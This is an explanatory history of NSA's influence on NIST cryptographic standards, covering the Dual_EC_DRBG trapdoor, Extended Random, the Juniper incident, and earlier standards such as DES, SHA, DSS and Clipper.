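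The programme that checks commercial encryption products gives some idea of the effect, with its 30 most recent reviews taking an average of 348 days each. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said its backlog had nevertheless fallen from almost two years in 2020 to about six months "in spite of the loss" of staff. Losing staff therefore does not always reduce output, but checking a product against a published standard is more routine and easier to automate than deciding whether a new design is sound.

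CyberScoop did not report that NSA was filling any of the gaps. The cuts have recreated the conditions in which NIST accepted NSA's help before. That is a reason to watch for such help now, but it does not prove that NSA is providing it.

### How much checking more staff would buy

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that outsiders contribute twelve technical items a year to a standards body, and that checking one properly takes half a person-year. If the body can spare two people, they can check four items a year, and the body takes the other eight on trust. If one of the twelve is flawed and the staff choose at random what to check, they have a one-in-three chance of examining the flawed item.

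The last column of the table accounts for secrecy. It assumes that three of the twelve items rest on classified reasons the staff cannot see, and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the twelve.

| People free to check | Items they can check | Chance of examining the flawed item | Same chance if three items are uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 67% |
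| 6 | 12 | 100% | 75% |

Doubling the staff from two to four raises the chance that someone examines the flawed item from one in three to two in three. The chance of catching the flaw is lower, because the checker may miss it. If checkers notice only half the flaws in what they examine, the chance of catching this one is one in six with two people and one in three with four. The new recruits must also know the right subject, since another expert on block ciphers would have done little to improve NIST's understanding of elliptic curves.

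Halving the number of contributions to six would improve the odds as much as doubling the staff, which supports Preneel's advice that NIST should publish fewer standards. Requiring contributors to supply enough evidence to halve the time each check takes would have the same effect. Richey suggested a rule of this kind to the Visiting Committee, under which anyone with a possible conflict of interest would have to prove, where feasible, that a design is secure.

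Sensible staff would not pick items at random. If a security agency supplied four of the twelve items, two people could check all four and leave the rest. Outside reviewers could do the same, but only if the draft named its sources. Naming them could raise these reviewers' chance of examining a flawed agency item from one in three to certainty, without any new staff.

### Would more money have been enough?

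There is a good case that secrecy and deference did more harm than the shortage of money and staff. NIST's staff had the expertise to argue for RSA, but Kammer overruled them, and more staff would not have prevented that. NIST dropped its public-key project in 1982 at NSA's request, not for lack of funds, and a bigger budget would not have made the request easier to refuse. NSA may have had good reasons for the request, as GAO made no judgement on whether its security concerns were valid.

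NIST's own account of what went wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG also suggests that a shortage of experts was only part of the problem. Richey reported that NIST staff identified the main causes as trust in NSA's expertise, reliance on a closed circle of specialists, group dynamics and informal record-keeping. Only the first has much to do with how many experts NIST employed. Felten added that NIST could "easily" have removed any doubt about NSA's elliptic curves by choosing the seeds itself in a public procedure.

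However, NIST ran the open competition that produced AES, widely regarded as its best standard, in the late 1990s, while the division's budget was falling. Cryptographers around the world did much of the checking, which they could do because nothing was classified.

The illustration suggests that secrecy begins to matter only when the body is well staffed. With two or four people, the three uncheckable items don't change the odds of examining a flawed item, because the staff can't get through even the nine they can check. But this holds only if flaws occur by accident. Someone who wanted to plant a flaw would put it among the classified items, where the staff would have no chance of examining it, however many of them there were.

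More money would therefore have helped NIST catch honest mistakes and avoid requirements that did not suit its users, like those in NIAP. It would have helped much less against deliberate sabotage, unless NIST had also been willing to refuse anything it could not check.

A standards body that refuses a security agency's content needs a replacement, and whether it can produce one depends partly on its staff. NIST can replace unexplained constants if it employs people who know how to generate new ones, but hiring more cryptographers would not let it replace a classified threat assessment, because it does not intercept communications.

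## How did a generator with a suspected trapdoor become a NIST standard?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random number generator that NSA supplied and NIST published in June 2006. NIST had known since 2005 that the design could contain a trapdoor. It could have removed the danger by replacing a few constants, but it kept NSA's constants and went on recommending the generator until newspapers reported on Edward Snowden's documents in 2013. Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from emails, drafts and meeting notes that NIST released in response to freedom of information requests.

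### Two points and a secret number

The generator's full name is Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator. An elliptic curve here is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation modulo a large prime number, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can compute sP quickly even when s is hundreds of bits long, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP.

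The standard fixes two public points, P and Q, and the generator holds a secret number s, called its state. In the version most people used, it produces output like this:

1. It multiplies P by s. The x-coordinate of the result, written x(sP), becomes the new state s′.
2. It multiplies Q by s′ and takes the x-coordinate, x(s′Q), which is 256 bits long.
3. It cuts off the first 16 bits and outputs the remaining 240, or 30 bytes.
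4. If the user needs more, it starts again from step 1, so the next state is x(s′P).

Someone who sees the output should learn nothing useful about the state. But an attacker who knows a number d for which P = dQ can take one output block, try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) values of the missing bits, and use the curve's equation to turn each resulting x-coordinate into a point. One of these points is s′Q. Multiplying it by d gives d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P, and the x-coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. The attacker can then run the generator forward exactly as the user does.

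*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains that about half the completed x-coordinates belong to no point on the curve, which leaves roughly 2¹⁵ candidates to search. The attacker then compares the output each candidate would produce with the next stretch of real output.

The same trick works with small whole numbers. Replace "multiply the point by s" with "raise the number to the power s and keep the remainder after dividing by 23". Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An attacker who sees the 17 and knows d computes 17³, which also leaves 14. (With numbers this small anyone could find d by trial and error. On the real curve that search is hopeless.)

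Whoever creates the points can easily know d by choosing it first and calculating one point from the other. They can instead prove that they don't know d by publishing a seed and using a hash function to derive Q from it. Unlike with NSA's elliptic curves, secretly trying many seeds would not help the designer, because finding d would be just as infeasible for each new Q.

### Drafting in a bankers' committee

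Dual EC first appeared in a draft by X9, a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) to write standards for the financial industry. Its project on random numbers, X9.82, began in 1998 and made little progress for years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined in 2003. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, he wrote that the project "eventually became mainly a US government effort" by NIST and NSA, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency.

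ISO was writing its own standard for random number generators at the time, without Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), a history by three cryptographers who are sharply critical of both agencies, the United States then objected to the whole document as lacking depth and offered a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft. The replacement included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later published.

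ISO adopted the American text and published it in 2005, before X9 or NIST had finished, although the other countries could have kept the text that most of them had just approved. The national bodies may not have known whose design they were accepting. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), a page on a website about the affair, found no author named for Dual EC in the ANSI, ISO or NIST documents.

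In July 2004 NIST held a public workshop on random numbers. NSA employees attended, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. He acknowledged that it was slow but said it offered "increased assurance" because its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem.

Kelsey emailed Johnson that October to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". If so, somebody had multiplied P by a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could have been generated openly, but NSA had blocked the idea and he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

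This was probably the best chance to stop Dual EC quietly. Kelsey had asked the right question, and the answer contained both the danger and the remedy, but he wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

### Warnings about the points

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, were on the fringes of the project and did understand the trapdoor. By January 2005 they had filed a provisional patent application describing it. They explained how investigators might use it to recover keys and how a designer could prevent it by deriving Q from a hash.

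Certicom took part in the X9 discussions but apparently did not report the problem there. Brown later said he had tried to make the possibility known, "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a 2006 paper. He had expected X9 and NIST to withdraw the default points once others publicised it. Meanwhile, the patent office had sent the application to the Department of Defense, which advised against keeping it secret, and the full text went online in July 2006.

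Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same weakness to the X9 group in 2005, according to Kelsey. NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. It wanted devices that already used those points to qualify for NIST's validation programme, and said it "would be reasonable" to let other users generate their own.

At this point NIST could simply have generated new points in a verifiably random way and made those the standard ones. Kelsey called this the "obvious choice" in his slides, but the group did not do it because the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" and at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. NIST later told its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that the Department of Defense was also using the algorithm.

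Instead, X9 and NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points. This concession had almost no practical value, because NIST advised against using the option, supposedly to avoid weak points, and its standard required NSA's points in any product submitted for validation. A manufacturer that distrusted NSA could therefore protect its customers only by giving up the certificate it needed to sell to the government. NIST also did not tell readers why they might want different points.

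### A bias that should have been enough

NIST published its own draft, Special Publication 800-90, in December 2005 and allowed about six and a half weeks for comments. The draft offered four generators, so anyone who needed an approved one could use it without choosing Dual EC. Even with every known optimisation, Dual EC was about a hundred times slower than the other three.

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was measurably biased because the generator cuts off too few bits. Each 240-bit block has 65,536 possible completions, and about half of them belong to points on the curve. The exact number averages 32,768 but typically differs from that by about 128, so some blocks are about 0.4% more likely than average and others less likely. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology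 improved the attack and called the generator insecure.

A bias this small would rarely help anyone read a message, and Gjøsteen called its practical impact modest. But a random number generator's output should be indistinguishable from random bits, and Dual EC's was not. Discarding more bits would have fixed this. It would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker has to guess every discarded bit. If the generator discarded 128 bits instead of 16, the attacker would face 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

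Felten told the Visiting Committee that NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. He thought the fix's effect on the trapdoor might explain NSA's advice. By his account, the connection between the bias and the trapdoor became known only later, so NIST's staff could not have considered it in 2006. But they knew that the generator failed their own requirement, and they published it in June 2006 without fixing the bias.

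### From publication to withdrawal

NIST revised the standard in March 2007, and the revision made the trapdoor more useful. The generator can mix extra input, such as the time of day, into its state whenever a user asks for new output. In the 2006 version, an attacker who saw a single block of output could calculate s′P, where s′ is the state. But the generator mixed the extra input into s′ before multiplying by P, so the attacker could not calculate the result from s′P, even if they knew the input. The 2007 version updates the state once more before mixing in the input. The attacker can recover this updated state and, if they can guess the input, mix it in themselves.

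NIST's stated reason for the change was to stop a thief who stole the current state from reconstructing earlier output. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* points out that reversing two steps would have done this more efficiently without restoring the trapdoor. It suggests, as a theory, that NSA noticed the obstacle and persuaded NIST to remove it, but says the intent is unclear. None of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues later carried out depended on the change.

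In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Ferguson, both of Microsoft, described the trapdoor in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting it. That November Bruce Schneier wrote in *Wired* that nobody should use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'" and would not withdraw the algorithm.

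The lack of evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers was a poor reason to keep the generator, since anyone who did know them would want to hide that knowledge. By then the weakness was public, and the several years of compromise in X9 no longer prevented a change, because NIST could have revised its own publication without the committee.

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on NSA's programme to influence commercial standards. The programme was part of a project called "SIGINT Enabling", which cost about $250 million a year. According to *The New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness in the 2006 standard. The agency had privately described its effort to get the standard through the international group as "a challenge in finesse".

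Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST issued a draft without the generator in April 2014 and the final revision in June 2015, nine years after the algorithm entered the standard.

### Why NIST kept it

In 2014 NIST's staff described their own mistakes to the outside panel. Vint Cerf of Google, a panel member, said they were "probably overly hard" on themselves. FedScoop's *Independent panel urges NIST to develop internal cryptography expertise* quoted Richey's summary of the causes, which began with trust in NSA's technical expertise. She added that people had raised the problems "several times – formally and informally" and that the team had discussed them and responded, but not effectively enough.

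Kelsey's working notes show how far NIST trusted the NSA. In an internal draft on how to choose a generator, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" above the passage on number theory and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys". Beside the argument for Dual EC's security he wrote, "I'm really blowing smoke here." NIST was asking the NSA to check the case for a generator that the NSA had supplied.

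The second cause was the small number of authors. X9 and NIST formally ran separate projects, but the same people wrote both standards, as Kelsey noted in a later set of slides, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. NIST could have used its version to re-examine what the X9 committee had accepted, but it seems to have adopted parts of the X9 text without a full review, as Lipner told the Visiting Committee.

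It was hard for outsiders to make up for this. X9 sold its standards, and NIST posted one draft for the 2004 workshop but took it down afterwards. NIST's standard listed Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as its authors and mentioned NSA's co-authors only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not tell who had designed Dual EC.

Group dynamics also mattered. Kelsey said Dual EC had a champion on the X9 editing committee, and members wanted existing products to comply with the finished standard. Companies had begun building products from drafts before the objections were settled, and those products became a reason not to change the drafts.

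NIST's record-keeping made the warnings easier to lose. Each author handled comments in their own way. The collection of public comments that NIST put online in 2014 omits both papers on the bias. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the official deadline, but NIST had acted on other late comments.

One NIST employee told the panel that the team had asked whether Dual EC contained a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether NIST ought to standardise anything that could contain one. Deciding whether a trapdoor was there meant judging NSA's honesty, and people who had worked with NSA's staff for years would naturally judge it favourably. The mathematics alone showed that a trapdoor was possible, and X9's members already had that mathematics by 2005.

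A lack of expertise explains only part of the failure. NIST could not check how NSA had made the points, but it didn't need a specialist in elliptic curves to recognize that it couldn't. Although NIST depended on NSA to judge Dual EC, it was free to refuse it because it had three other generators and a written procedure for making new points.

### Products and a reported payment

Ordinarily, a slow and distrusted generator would have done little harm, because few people would have chosen it. NIST told the panel that more than 50 validated products included Dual EC, but cautioned that this did not mean many people used it. Most of those products offered it as one of several options.

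The important exception was BSAFE, an encryption library from RSA Security that other companies built into their products. BSAFE used Dual EC unless a developer chose another generator. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default method. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, defended the default at the company's 2014 conference. He said RSA's market for encryption tools had increasingly narrowed to the federal government and its suppliers, and that Dual EC had helped RSA meet certification requirements.

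Certification may explain why RSA included Dual EC, but not why RSA made it the default. The same NIST standard contained three faster generators, any of which would have met the certification requirement.

### What an attack would cost

Whether the trapdoor would work on real traffic depended on the protocol as well as the mathematics. In TLS, the IETF protocol that secures web connections, each side begins by sending the other some random bytes unencrypted. Both sides then generate secret values, often with the same generator they used for the public bytes. Anyone who knows d can use the public bytes to predict the secret ones, but the standard exchange guarantees only 28 consecutive random bytes, slightly less than one block of Dual EC.

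Checkoway and colleagues tested four software libraries. Nobody outside NSA could be expected to know d for the official points, so the researchers substituted their own points, for which they knew d. They then used a cluster of 16 processors to attack connections to servers running each library.

| Library | Consecutive bytes the attacker sees | Longest time to break a connection |
|---|---|---|
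| RSA BSAFE for C | 31–60 | about 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, with data from an earlier connection | 28 | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection only | about 30 | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), extra input known | 32 | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), exact microsecond unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

The C version of BSAFE was so easy to attack because it sent a whole block of consecutive output. With only 28 bytes, the attacker has to guess another 16 bits, which multiplies the work by 65,536. These times are for a small academic cluster, and about 1,000 processors would bring most of the attacks under a minute. An eavesdropper could also record a connection and break it years later.

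OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use, had to be repaired because its Dual EC code did not run at all, although that version had passed validation. If nobody had noticed the fault, probably nobody was using the code, which supports NIST's caution about counting validated products. The repaired library could also be the hardest to attack because it mixed the time, a counter and a process number into each request, and every unknown bit of these doubled the attacker's work.

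### Extended Random

In 2008 Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of NSA proposed an addition to TLS called Extended Random, in which each side would send a longer string of random bytes. They acknowledged funding from the Department of Defense. The department's stated reason was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity".

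Bernstein and colleagues found no security problem that this would solve. The 28 bytes in ordinary TLS already make an accidental repeat extremely unlikely, even after a billion billion connections. But the extra bytes would spare someone who knew d from having to guess those 16 additional bits. They would also make attacks feasible on two larger versions of Dual EC, for which ordinary TLS reveals too little output.

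The IETF never standardised Extended Random or three similar proposals. BSAFE supported Extended Random as an option, but it was switched off in the version that Checkoway and colleagues obtained. A 2012 study of internet traffic found requests for it in about one connection in 77,000. Committees propose many useless features, so its uselessness doesn't prove hostile intent. But an NSA employee co-wrote the proposal, and its only known practical effect was to make an NSA-supplied generator easier to break.

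### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks makes equipment that companies and governments use for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry private traffic over the public internet. In December 2015 it announced that unknown attackers had inserted code into ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. The code let them control the devices remotely with a hidden password, and it also let them decrypt VPN traffic. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016) traced the decryption weakness to a change in Q, a constant in the Dual EC generator.

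Juniper had thought two precautions made its use of Dual EC safe. According to the technology magazine CIO, the company had said that it generated its own points and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Either precaution could have been enough. But Willem Pinckaers, an independent researcher, found an error in the code that was supposed to send the output to the second generator, so the raw output could leak. The attackers needed only to replace Juniper's Q with one for which they knew d.

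Nobody has publicly shown that these attackers had any connection with NSA, and they did not need NSA's secret number. That makes the case more troubling for anyone who defends a trapdoor as a way to let in only one agency. Dual EC let intruders install their own trapdoor by changing a constant, which looked much less suspicious than adding a program to copy out keys. Felten had warned in 2014 that a software maker or a malicious insider could do the same by substituting points.

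### Did NSA keep the secret number?

Researchers have proved mathematically, and confirmed by experiment, that anyone who knows d can predict Dual EC's output. NIST has confirmed that the official points came from the generator's designers at NSA. Johnson's email is good, though second-hand, evidence that someone created Q from a secret number. If so, NSA could have obtained d when Q was created.

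The claim that NSA kept d and used it is an inference. Lipner was less sure of a deliberate trapdoor than Felten and Rivest, and said that NIST's account revealed "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the algorithm. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed the claims based on Snowden's documents. In the passage that named the 2006 standard, *The New York Times* said only that the classified memos "appear to confirm" the suspicion.

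Richard George, technical director of NSA's protective side from 2003 to 2011, gave the fullest public defence. In a May 2014 talk, he said NSA had wanted the generator for its own use and had told the standards group that "nobody else is gonna use it", because it was ugly and slow. He said others could choose any parameters they liked. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover data in real life, and that no one had done so.

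Checkoway and colleagues had done that and posted their results the month before. The rest of George's account fits badly with the validation rule, which kept other users from freely choosing their own points. It fits worse with the reported payment to RSA, because an agency that expected nobody else to use a generator had little reason to pay to make it a default. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from NSA on the validation rule, the payment, or its instruction to Johnson.

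The inference is therefore strong, but it rests on several pieces of conduct that are hard to explain innocently, and no outsider has ever produced the secret number d. Even if NSA were innocent, it could not easily clear itself, because nobody can prove that they have destroyed a number. Generating Q from a public seed before the standard was published would have settled the question without anyone having to take NSA's word.

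## Has NSA's help made civilian standards stronger or weaker?

Dual EC is the worst known result of NSA's help, but it is not typical. In four older standards, NSA's technical work mostly stood up well to later attack. But in at least two of them, the agency wanted limits that would preserve its own access to protected data.

### DES: better tables and a shorter key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, wanted a cipher for unclassified government data but had few sources for one. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography policy and knowledge were largely NSA's domain until the 1970s. The bureau's first public call for designs, in May 1973, produced nothing usable. Smid and Branstad, two of the bureau's staff, recalled in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) that it asked NSA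 to evaluate any designs that arrived, or to provide one if none did. IBM answered a second call in August 1974 with a cipher that grew out of its work for banks.

NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help. According to an internal history that NSA has since declassified, the concern was that a good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages the agency wanted to read. But NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defence-industry telephone calls on a large scale, which was a reason to improve protection at home. Once the agency had decided to help, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". The question was whether a cipher could resist every attack except a search through all its keys, and still be weak enough for someone with a very large budget to break it that way.

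NSA tried to make the Data Encryption Standard (DES) stronger in one way and weaker in another. It helped IBM strengthen the cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes, but it also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits.

Each of the eight S-boxes replaces six bits with four. They are the only nonlinear part of DES, and without them the cipher would be trivial to break. IBM did not publish its rules for choosing them for twenty years. Coppersmith, one of the designers, then set out the rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) to dispel the suspicion that the S-boxes hid a trapdoor.

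The rules were meant to defeat differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES combines the key with each message by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Each message is combined with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. Without knowing the key, the attacker can follow that difference through every step of the cipher's 16 rounds except the S-boxes, where they have to guess the most likely result. If the two encrypted messages differ as predicted, the guesses were probably right and the attacker can work out some of the key.

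IBM's rules made these bets unlikely to succeed. For any given input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference, so a bet on one S-box wins no more than a quarter of the time. Other rules spread the difference across at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best attack has to get through 12 rounds this way, which takes about 19 bets. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning them all is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

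The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out differential cryptanalysis independently in the late 1980s. Their attack on DES needs about 160 trillion messages, or more than a thousand terabytes of data. The attacker must choose every message and get the target's machine to encrypt it. Coppersmith reasonably called this infeasible.

How much credit NSA deserves is less clear. Coppersmith wrote that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and mentioned only "technical advice" from NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design. But Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Richard George, the NSA official who later defended Dual EC, telling a conference that "we had to change the S-boxes". NSA's internal history fits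 his version better than the committee's, though George had reconstructed the story from old papers and admitted that the notes of different NSA teams did not always agree. None of these accounts suggests that NSA weakened the S-boxes.

The bureau had no good way to check them. IBM withheld some of its design rules at NSA's request, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Mathematicians at a public workshop judged DES sound but complained that they could not assess all of it.

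Anyone could check the key length, by contrast, because that took only arithmetic. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, wrote to the bureau in October 1975 that DES was "probably secure against commercial assault" but might be "extremely vulnerable" to an intelligence agency. NSA was hoping for almost exactly that, though Hellman didn't know it. He proposed a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, and put its cost at $20 million. It would have tried every key in about 20 hours. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought such a machine would take years to build and between six months and ten years to run.

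Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie also argued that if DES used a 64-bit key instead of a 56-bit one, trying every possible key would be beyond even an intelligence agency's budget. NSA had asked for a 48-bit key, which they said would expose DES to "almost any reasonable sized organization".

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed US encryption policy, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second. It found the key to a test message in 56 hours, which was fairly lucky because it had tried only about a quarter of the keys. The table shows how long a search through all the keys would take at that speed. An average search would take half as long.

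| Key length | Origin | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | NSA's request | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | The compromise in DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's starting point | 6.6 years |

The bureau shares the blame for the short key. According to Smid and Branstad, vendors and users agreed that a longer key would have cost little more, but they considered 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years. Some also worried that a change would make DES products impossible to export. The bureau published the standard unchanged in January 1977 and promised to review it every five years. It was still in force 21 years later, and EFF cited a count of 747 products that used it. George said NSA's evaluators had never expected it to last so long.

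### SHA: a repair without a reason

The Secure Hash Algorithm is a simpler case, because nobody disputes that NSA designed it. NIST adopted the algorithm in May 1993. Less than a year later, NIST announced that NSA's researchers had found a flaw in their own design. NIST called the flaw minor and did not describe it.

NIST published the repair in its *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994). The algorithm reads a message in blocks of sixteen 32-bit words and expands each block to 80 words, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. NSA added a step that rotates each new word by one bit. Schneier (1994) noted in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* that this was "exactly one additional line" of low-level code.

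The rotation matters because XOR only combines bits in the same position. In the first version, the fifth bit of every new word depended only on the fifth bits of earlier words, so an attacker could study the stretched block as 32 separate columns. The rotation moves bits into the next column, so a small change to the message spreads across the whole block.

NIST invited public comments until October 1994. Readers could confirm that the new line was easy to program, but they could hardly judge the repair without knowing what fault it fixed. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) made the revised version, SHA-1, effective on 2 October 1995, more than 17 months after the announcement. NIST had told users that they could keep their existing products in the meantime.

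The French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published the first serious attack on the original version, now called SHA-0, in 1998. It exploited the separate columns and did not work on SHA-1. At a conference in August 2004, researchers announced that they had broken SHA-0 completely, but they had defeated only a weakened variant of SHA-1 (NIST 2004). SHA-1 lasted until 2017, when researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced two different files with the same fingerprint.

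NSA repaired the weakness about four years before anyone else published it. An agency that wanted to exploit the flaw could have kept quiet, so the repair is the best evidence that NSA's protective side did its job. It also shows that NSA's skill has limits, because the agency's own evaluators missed the flaw the first time.

### The Digital Signature Standard

In August 1991, NIST proposed a signature standard based on an NSA algorithm. The algorithm's security depends partly on the size of a public prime number called the modulus, and the first proposal fixed its length at 512 bits. A longer modulus makes it harder to find a signer's secret key and forge signatures.

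The proposal came out of the joint working group that, according to EPIC, also developed the Clipper chip. Documents released later show that in January 1990 NIST staff reported that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to reconcile the needs of NSA, NIST and the public. They also show that in July NIST's members of the group suggested to their director, John Lyons, that national security concerns were hampering the work. Lyons could have appealed under the 1989 memorandum, but in May 1992 he told a House committee that he had not referred a single issue to the White House since taking office.

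Critics outside government had more success. Researchers at Bellcore, a telephone research company, pointed out that whoever chose the prime could pick a weak one and then forge the signatures of everyone who used it. NSA answered in a statement to a Houston newspaper reporter, who published it in full (Abernathy (1992), in *The NSA Papers*). The agency denied weakening the standard. It said that experts considered this trapdoor trivial and that every public-key signature system had the same problem.

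But after outsiders found a possible trapdoor, NIST asked NSA for a remedy, and NSA reported that it had designed a procedure, which anybody could check, for generating primes that avoided the weak ones. NIST also planned to allow a modulus of up to 1,024 bits, and the final 1994 standard did. Dual EC got no such remedy, although one would have been just as easy.

The critics were right about the first limit. In 2015 academic researchers attacked 512-bit primes used in a closely related system. After about a week of preparation for each prime, they could find an individual secret key in roughly a minute. Nobody has published a comparable attack on the much longer primes in later versions of the standard.

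It is uncertain whether NSA wanted a 512-bit modulus for its own benefit. The standard is used only to sign messages, so a short modulus would have helped the agency forge signatures but not read private messages. One possible innocent reason is that a short modulus ran faster on the slow chips of 1991. NSA had also approved the algorithm for signing classified data in selected systems, which would have been reckless if it knew of a serious flaw.

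NSA's preference for its own algorithm over RSA is easier to explain as self-interest. RSA can encrypt as well as sign, so a federal RSA standard would have spread strong encryption along with signatures. NSA gave other reasons, including that users outside government would pay no royalties on its algorithm.

### Clipper and Skipjack

The White House announced the Clipper chip, the hardware behind the Escrowed Encryption Standard, in April 1993. The chip was meant for telephones and used a classified NSA cipher called Skipjack. With every call, it sent an escrow field containing an encrypted copy of the call's key, which investigators could decrypt with the chip's master key.

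Because the public could not inspect Skipjack, the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it in secret. One was Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. In July 1993 the reviewers reported that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack. But they had little time and relied heavily on NSA's earlier evaluations.

Their judgement has held up. After NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. Skipjack's 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key. EFF's machine would have needed about 435,000 years to try them all if it tested Skipjack keys as fast as DES keys.

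The mistake was in the escrow field, but the reviewers had reported only on the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype device and found that the receiving chip checked the field with a checksum only 16 bits long. A user could therefore generate random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 tries on average, and send that one in place of the real field. Skipjack would still protect the call, but investigators would find no usable key in the field.

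Blaze's attack defeated the government's access but did not weaken users' secrecy. The flaw was very likely an honest mistake by NSA, and Blaze, an outsider, found it within months of getting a device to test.

### Should NIST have trusted NSA?

With both DES and Clipper, NSA seems to have tried to remove every shortcut that a stranger might find, while keeping one way in that it expected only the US government to be able to use. For DES that was an expensive search through the keys, and for Clipper it was the escrowed master keys. A trapdoor in Dual EC would fit this pattern too. NSA's help therefore made these standards stronger against most attackers and weaker against NSA. For DES, this held only until others could afford the search, as a small charity could by 1998.

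NIST and its predecessor could see the limits, because a key's length and the existence of an escrow field cannot be hidden, but they could not tell whether NSA's unexplained changes fixed weaknesses or added trapdoors.

The best argument for relying on NSA is that it knew things civilians did not, and used some of that knowledge to protect them. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s. Academics broke a four-round version in 1988 and an eight-round version two years later, using early forms of differential cryptanalysis. DES, designed in the 1970s, already resisted such attacks. The National Bureau of Standards had no cryptographers of its own, and could easily have chosen a cipher as weak as FEAL if NSA had refused to help. NSA also had good reason to want DES to be sound, since it recommended that the Federal Reserve use DES to transfer funds.

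George added that publishing DES gave outside researchers their first big problem and ended NSA's monopoly. Schneier thought releasing it was the biggest cryptography mistake NSA ever made, for much the same reason. On this view, relying on NSA for DES helped create the experts who later made such reliance less necessary.

The usual reply is that none of this helped anyone choosing a cipher at the time. A bank in 1977 knew that NSA had been involved and that some of the design reasons were secret, but it could not tell from that whether the tables contained a trapdoor. The public learned of differential cryptanalysis in 1990, and Coppersmith's explanation followed in 1994.

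This reply is right about what the bank could know, but the bank still benefited, because the tables protected its messages whether or not it had reason to trust them. The harm came later, when the reputation NSA had earned from DES made NIST's staff more willing to accept Dual EC's constants on trust.

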